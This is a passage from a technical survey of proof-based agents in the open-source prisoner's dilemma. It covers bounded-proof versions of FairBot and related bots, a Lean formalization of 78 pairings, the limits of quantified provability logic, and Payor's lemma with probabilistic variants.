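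If a sentence refers to a program by its code number, swapping the action symbols leaves that number unchanged, so the sentence still refers to the original program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name a program and its mirror image with a shared code number plus the action symbols, in one order for the program and in the other for its mirror image. Swapping the symbols in a program's name then gives the name of its mirror image.

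It follows that if we replace both programs in a match by their mirror images, both actions change. Each search succeeds exactly when the mirrored search does, because the two proofs have the same length. For FairBotₖ and CupodBot(k), this replacement only makes the players trade places:

1. Suppose FairBotₖ takes action a and CupodBot(k) takes action b.
2. In the mirrored match, CupodBot(k) replaces FairBotₖ, so it takes the opposite of a.
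3. The mirrored match has the same two players, so CupodBot(k) still takes b. Hence b is the opposite of a.
4. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

This holds for every k, even very small ones, because the argument doesn't need any proof to fit within the limit.

The result depends on the symmetry of the proof system. FairBotₖ would cooperate if it could prove within k symbols that CupodBot(k)'s search fails, and CupodBot(k) would defect if it could prove the same about FairBotₖ's search. In a symmetric system, either both proofs exist or neither does. If both existed, both searches would succeed, contradicting the proofs, so neither exists. In a system that favors one action, one proof might exist without the other.

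### DIMCID defects against everyone

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID(k) defects against any given opponent once k is large enough. This refutes a worked example in which Critch and colleagues state that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot, a claim that looks right because CooperateBot never defects.

Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID(k) searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so a proof of p needs only a few more steps to become a proof of this conditional. If p has a short enough proof, DIMCID(k) therefore finds a proof of the conditional and defects, which makes p true. By Critch's theorem, PA proves p for large k. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

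This is a spurious proof like the one that makes Rule 1 take the $5. A proof that DIMCID(k) doesn't cooperate also proves every conditional that begins "if I cooperate". CIMCIC(k) doesn't have this problem. A short proof that it defects would make it cooperate, and PA proves only true sentences, so no such proof exists.

Critch's earlier blog post reports the same behavior for an agent called IndignationBot, which defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else, for that matter".

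The correction also settles FairBotₖ against DIMCID(k). Since DIMCID(k) defects for large k, there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBotₖ defects too.

### Matches that are still open

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against a copy of itself, and determined the outcomes of 69. The other nine all involve FairBotₖ or CIMCIC(k), and each requires an agent to find a proof that some search fails.

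An example is FairBotₖ against CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot(k)'s and otherwise cooperates. FairBotₖ has different code, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ has to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which also has the limit k, finds nothing. FairBotₖ can easily prove that its code differs from CupodBot(k)'s, but it also has to prove that the search won't find a proof that they are the same. For this, PA has to prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

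The match between CupodBot(k) and CIMCIC(k) depends on two such searches:

- If CIMCIC(k) proves that its cooperation implies CupodBot(k)'s, both cooperate.
- If it doesn't, but CupodBot(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, both defect.
- If neither finds its proof, CupodBot(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

For each of the nine matches, Duclaux and colleagues proved that if the search succeeds, PA can also prove ¬□ₙ⊥ in about n symbols. Showing that an agent finds its proof would therefore solve the bounded consistency problem. If PA has no proof of ¬□ₙ⊥ that short, the searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues list the outcomes with failed searches in their main table, but they present this as a convention and also give the alternatives.

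Critch and colleagues list broader problems too, such as finding a version of GL that tracks proof lengths. With such a logic, the Haskell program that calculates matches between modal agents could also report how large a proof limit each agent needs.

Another problem adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The aim is to design an agent that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, defects if it can prove only mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. Its search for a proof of mutual defection matters only if it fails to find a proof of mutual cooperation, so its opponent may again have to reason about a failed search.

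### What Lean has checked

Duclaux and colleagues' formalization covers the proof system, the symmetry argument and the results for all 78 pairings. For the nine open matches, Lean has checked which outcome follows if the search succeeds and which follows if it fails. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every proof, so the proofs' correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them. A reader still has to check that the definitions mean what they should. There are ten, on top of the library by Saitou and Noguchi.

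The formalization proves what the programs do without running them, because searching through all possible proofs would take far too long. Results that rely only on soundness hold for every k. For example, FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because no proof of any length shows that DefectBot cooperates. Results that need a proof to fit within the limit, even FairBotₖ's cooperation with CooperateBot, hold only for large k.

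### Matches with and without a limit

In this table, the first letter is the first agent's action. The unlimited results come from the same calculation by worlds as before. For example, the equations for FairBot against CupodBot are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p, where p means that FairBot cooperates and q means that CupodBot cooperates. The solutions are □⊥ for p and ¬□⊥ for q, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Both agents use the limit k for every search, except where the table shows otherwise.

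| Match | No limit | With a limit | Status with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | Proved for large k |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | Proved for large k |
| FairBot against DefectBot | D, D | D, D | Proved for every k |
| CupodBot against CupodBot | D, D | D, D | Proved for large k |
| FairBot against CupodBot | D, C | D, C | Proved for every k in a symmetric proof system |
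| CIMCIC against CIMCIC | C, C | C, C | Proved for large k |
| CIMCIC against FairBot | C, C | C, C | Proved for large k |
| DIMCID against CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | Proved for large k, correcting an earlier example |
| FairBot against DIMCID | D, D | D, D | Proved for large k |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | Proved for every k |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C or D, D | Open; C, C for large k if PrudentBot has the larger limit K for its search about DefectBot |
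| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C, C | C, C or D, D | Open; C, C for large k with the same change |
| FairBot against CupodTrollBot | D, C | D, C or C, C | Open |
| CupodBot against CIMCIC | C, D | C, D or D, D or C, C | Open |

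## Agents that GL cannot describe

A modal formula can describe an agent only if the agent's action depends on what PA proves about its opponent's behavior in particular matches. A plausible agent might instead compare source code, consider how an opponent would treat every possible agent, or act on a probability rather than a proof. Each of these changes invalidates a different part of the calculation.

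### Agents that compare code

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and no modal formula gives its action against every opponent. Any single match is still easy to work out, because the result can be proved in PA by comparing the two agents' code.

Barasz and colleagues prove this using two definitions. Agents Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent if, for every agent W, PA proves that Y cooperates with W exactly when Z does. An agent X is behavioral if PA proves [X(Y)=C] ↔ [X(Z)=C] whenever Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent.

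Every modal agent is behavioral. Suppose X has the formula φ and the list X₁, ..., Xₙ. Then PA proves both of these:

[X(Y)=C] ↔ φ([Y(X)=C], [Y(X₁)=C], ..., [Y(Xₙ)=C])
[X(Z)=C] ↔ φ([Z(X)=C], [Z(X₁)=C], ..., [Z(Xₙ)=C])

If Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent, PA proves that each input in the first line is equivalent to the one below it. By D1, PA also proves that these equivalences are provable, so we can replace one input with the other even inside boxes. The two right sides are therefore equivalent, and so are the left sides.

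CliqueBot is not behavioral, so it can't be a modal agent. Let K(x) be CliqueBot's formula, and let K′(x) be "K(x) and 0 = 0". PA proves that K and K′ act alike against every opponent, but their codes differ, so K cooperates with itself and defects against K′.

K and K′ differ in how safe they are, as FairBot and JustBot do. K cooperates only with K, which cooperates back, but K′ cooperates with K even though K defects against K′.

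We could give CliqueBot a list of other agents' source codes to accept, as long as those agents would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to do all the relevant reasoning outside the program.

We can still use GL to work out how modal agents treat CliqueBot. Neither a modal agent nor any agent on its list has CliqueBot's code, so PA proves that CliqueBot defects against all of them. The modal agent's formula therefore gets the same inputs as it would against DefectBot, so the agent acts the same way against both. FairBot and PrudentBot, for example, defect against both.

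A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* would prefer to define agents as programs that receive both players' code and can call a theorem prover. CliqueBot can then be written in one line that checks whether the two codes are equal. The drawback is that some programs never return an answer, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

### Agents that test every opponent

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. A more natural check might be whether any agent can exploit the opponent. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent that cooperates with an opponent Y if some formal system proves that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with the agent. They leave open whether there is a tractable way to study such agents.

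An agent Y is unexploitable if every agent Z that Y cooperates with also cooperates with Y. GL can't express "every agent Z" because its variables stand for whole sentences. PA has quantifiers, but if agents can be arbitrary formulas, expressing unexploitability would require a single formula that defines, for any code Z, whether Z's formula is true of Y. No such formula exists, because arithmetic can't define its own truth.

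We can avoid this problem by considering only programs and counting a program that never answers as defecting. PA can then express "Z cooperates with Y", because it means that a certain finite computation exists.

Let Q be a program that cooperates with Y if ZFC proves that Y is unexploitable and PA proves that Y cooperates with Q. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, we can work out several of its matches by hand:

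- **FairBot.** ZFC proves that PA is sound, and hence that FairBot is unexploitable. PA can check this ZFC proof, so it proves that Q's first condition holds. That leaves the same equations as for two FairBots, and both programs cooperate.
- **A copy of Q.** Q also cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does, so ZFC proves that Q is unexploitable. The rest of the argument is the same, and both copies cooperate.
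- **CooperateBot.** DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, and ZFC can prove this. Q therefore defects.
- **JustBot.** A program that recognizes FairBot's code can exploit JustBot, so Q defects.

Q cooperates with FairBot and defects against JustBot, although the two are behaviorally equivalent. Q is therefore not a modal agent.

Q would defect against FairBot if it used any PA+n in place of ZFC, because PA+n can't prove that FairBot is safe from exploitation by an opponent that cooperates exactly when □ⁿ⊥ is true. The proof would require PA+n to prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is false at world n.

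### Why adding quantifiers to GL doesn't help

Each of Q's matches needed its own argument. To get a general method, we could add predicates and quantifiers to GL. A realization then replaces each predicate with an arithmetical formula with the same number of free variables, and □A(x) means that PA proves the sentence we get by putting the number x into A.

The order of □ and "for every" now matters. If PA proves a general statement, it proves every case, so □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x) is a law. The converse, ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x), is called the Barcan formula. *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) notes that it is not a law.

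Weaver's counterexample to a similar inference also works against the Barcan formula. If A(x) is "x does not code a proof of ⊥", PA proves ∀x □A(x). But □∀x A(x) means that PA proves its own consistency, which is equivalent to □⊥. The Barcan formula would therefore imply □⊥, which is false. For the same reason, PA might prove of each opponent separately that it can't exploit Y, but be unable to prove that no opponent can.

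Logicians hoped that GL's axioms, ordinary predicate logic and a few principles of this kind would generate all the laws. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2021) reports that Franco Montagna found a law that these axioms don't prove. Valery Vardanyan and Vann McGee then independently proved that the set of laws is Π⁰₂-complete.

A Π⁰₂ question has the form "for every x, is there a y such that R(x, y)?", where a program can check R. One example is whether a program halts on every input, since this means that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. Whether a formula is a law is also a Π⁰₂ question, because a formula is a law if for every realization there is a PA proof of it. A Π⁰₂-complete question is at least as hard as every other Π⁰₂ question. The laws of GL have a definition of the same form, so de Almeida Borges and Joosten call it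 "a little miracle" that they are decidable.

It follows that quantified provability logic has no complete axiom system. Suppose a program could list axioms from which exactly the laws can be derived. By going through all derivations, we could list the laws, and so, by completeness, list exactly the programs that halt on every input. We could then write a new program that, on input n, runs the nth listed program on n and returns a different answer. The new program halts on every input, so it must be on the list, but it differs from every listed program.

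Agents' actions depend on what is true, and the set of quantified formulas that are true under every realization, the counterpart of GLS, is even harder to describe. Sergei Artemov proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this set. George Boolos and Vann McGee later showed that we couldn't decide membership in it even if we could look up whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true.

Vardanyan's result holds even for formulas with a single one-place predicate and no nested boxes. *No Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, by Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge, extends it to most other theories.

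Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze proved that the fragment with only one variable is still decidable. One variable is enough to say that a particular agent Y is unexploitable, if we use one predicate for "Y cooperates with z" and another for "z cooperates with Y". But a definition of Q needs two variables, one for its opponent and one for the opponent's opponents. De Almeida Borges and Joosten found a decidable fragment that allows any number of variables, but it has no "if" or "not", so it can't express unexploitability.

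Vardanyan's theorem rules out a general procedure, like the one for GL, that decides every formula. It doesn't make any particular match unsolvable, as Q's matches show.

### Agents that act on probabilities

FairBot needs a proof and ignores weaker evidence. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about the program's behavior before any proof is available. Logical induction can provide this. It assigns prices to arithmetical sentences as if they were stocks and updates the prices as a slow process finds proofs. The prices must not let any polynomial-time trader make unlimited profits at limited risk.

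Suppose an agent assigns a probability to every sentence, and let Bel(φ) mean that φ's probability is above a fixed threshold c. If we read □ as Bel, axiom K fails. For example, let c be 0.9, and draw one ticket at random from 100 tickets numbered 1 to 100. Let a be "the number is at most 92" and b be "the number is at most 84". The probability of a is 0.92. The conditional a → b is false only for the eight tickets from 85 to 92, so its probability is also 0.92. But the probability of b is only 0.84, so Bel(b) is false even though Bel(a) and Bel(a → b) are true.

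Demski (2023) calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that K still guarantees b a probability above 2c − 1. With c = 0.9, one use of K lowers the threshold to 0.8, and applying it to two beliefs at that level lowers it to 0.6. Line 6 in the proof of Löb's theorem would then give a weaker belief in φ than the assumption requires. This failure removes the Löbian obstacle for probabilistic agents, but also the argument by which FairBots cooperate.

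### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a related result with a shorter proof, which Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, used to design cooperating agents. Payor's lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. The proof is:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and K from line 1.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 3.
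5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't use □φ → □□φ or construct a self-referential sentence with the diagonal lemma. (We still need the lemma to define agents that refer to themselves.)

For PA, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x. But it also holds in logics where Löb's theorem fails. A commenter on Critch's post gives a proof that works in every Kripke model, even one with infinite paths or worlds that see themselves. Suppose the assumption is true at every world, but x is false at u:

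1. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false.
2. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false.
3. But □x is true at v, so x is true at every world v sees, which is a contradiction.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) presents this argument as preferable because it goes only two worlds deep, compared with four in the paper's version of the Löbian argument.

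### Groups that cooperate without Löb's theorem

Critch's theorem about groups holds for any number of agents. With three agents, let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third agent cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, the statement that they all cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system that extends PA, and □ᴱφ means that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □ᴱE → E. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch calls a group trustworthy when this conditional is true, so each agent cooperates if it verifies that the group is trustworthy.

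If all three systems prove □ᴱE → E, all three agents cooperate, so

□ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E

Necessitation and K hold for □ᴱ because they hold for each system separately. Payor's lemma then implies that everyone cooperates. Critch estimates that this proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

Commenters worried that the condition might be too easy to meet, because an agent that could prove ¬□ᴱE would cooperate even with a defector. This can't happen if all the agents use PA, because PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable.

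The protection can fail if the agents use different systems. Suppose A searches for proofs in PA+1 and plays against DefectBot, to which we assign PA. E is refutable, so □ᴱE implies that PA is inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves ¬□ᴱE, and A cooperates with DefectBot. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 doesn't have this problem, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

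When everyone uses PA, these agents cooperate under the same condition as FairBot. With two players, A's condition is □(□E → E), which is equivalent to □E, so A ↔ □(A ∧ B). By the rule for equations with one box, this becomes A ↔ □B. With three players, the same rule gives A ↔ □(B ∧ C), so each agent cooperates if PA proves that both of the others do.

Payor's own two-player agent cooperates if PA proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Its equation is A ↔ □(□A → B), and the same rule gives A ↔ □B. *Is there only one FairBot?* derives this result from the uniqueness of fixed points. Payor also conceded, in a note added to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, that these agents may be closer to using Löb's theorem than they first seemed. Payor's lemma can therefore lead to new behavior only if □ means something other than provability in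 PA.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

The proof of Payor's lemma uses K only once, at line 2, and there a weaker rule is enough: if x → y is a theorem, then so is Bel(x) → Bel(y). Demski's 2023 post derives this rule and necessitation from two axioms about probability:

- If φ is a theorem, then it is a theorem that φ has probability 1.
- If φ → ψ is a theorem, then it is a theorem that ψ is at least as probable as φ.

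The proof then works with Bel in place of □. These axioms are trivially consistent, because assigning probability 1 to every sentence satisfies them. To exclude that assignment, Demski considers adding two axioms, that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that probabilities obey the usual addition rule. The post leaves open whether all four axioms are consistent when sentences can refer to their own probabilities, as in "this sentence has a probability below 0.5".

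Even if they are consistent, agents built on them have a serious weakness. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever Bel(Bel(E) → E) is true, and it plays DefectBot. The system then proves:

1. ¬E, because DefectBot defects.
2. E has probability 0, by the added axiom.
3. ¬Bel(E), because 0 is not above the threshold.
4. Bel(E) → E, because its first part is false.
5. Bel(Bel(E) → E), by necessitation.

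So the agent cooperates with DefectBot. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents PA from taking the step that corresponds to line 3, but nothing prevents that step here.

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to settle the question of consistency by using a logic known to be consistent, which Paul Christiano and others introduced in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Its reflection principle states that if φ's probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, then the sentence stating this has probability 1.

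Kumar's proof assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski gave a counterexample in a comment. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below 1". If L's probability were below 1, then by the reflection principle that fact would have probability 1. But that fact is L itself, so L must have probability 1. L is therefore false and unprovable, even though it has probability 1. Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" in an added note, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

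We can get a similar result in this logic without the faulty assumption, but the argument also shows how little the agents require. Take any sentence E whose probability is not exactly c:

- If E's probability is above c, so is the probability of Bel(E) → E, because E implies it.
- If E's probability is below c, the reflection principle gives ¬Bel(E) a probability of 1, so Bel(E) → E also has probability 1.

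In both cases, Bel(Bel(E) → E) is true. The agents therefore cooperate with each other, but they also cooperate with everyone else, except in the borderline case. A FairBot that cooperates if it assigns its opponent's cooperation a probability above c still defects against DefectBot.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) explains the underlying difference. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □x → x only if it proves x. A probabilistic agent, however, can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while considering x very unlikely, so its trust in its own beliefs is not evidence that x is true. We could also require the agent to believe that its opponent will cooperate, but then Bel(Bel(E) → E) would no longer be enough to make it cooperate, and Payor's lemma would not apply.

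Another comment on Kumar's post considers three unreliable agents, each of which cooperates only with some probability when its condition holds. If each probability is above two thirds, the chance that all three cooperate is above zero, and a version of the lemma still holds for a low enough threshold. Demski replied that this conclusion is weaker because it gives only a probability that everyone cooperates, and that probability is useful only if the agents' estimates are good.

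In a 2025 post, Demski still considers Payor's lemma more promising than Löb's theorem for probabilistic agents. Cooperation between two proof-based agents can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1, although this should hardly matter to an agent confident in both. But Demski hasn't found a general decision procedure based on the lemma and isn't sure how to construct one. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a topic page last edited in May 2026, likewise describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.
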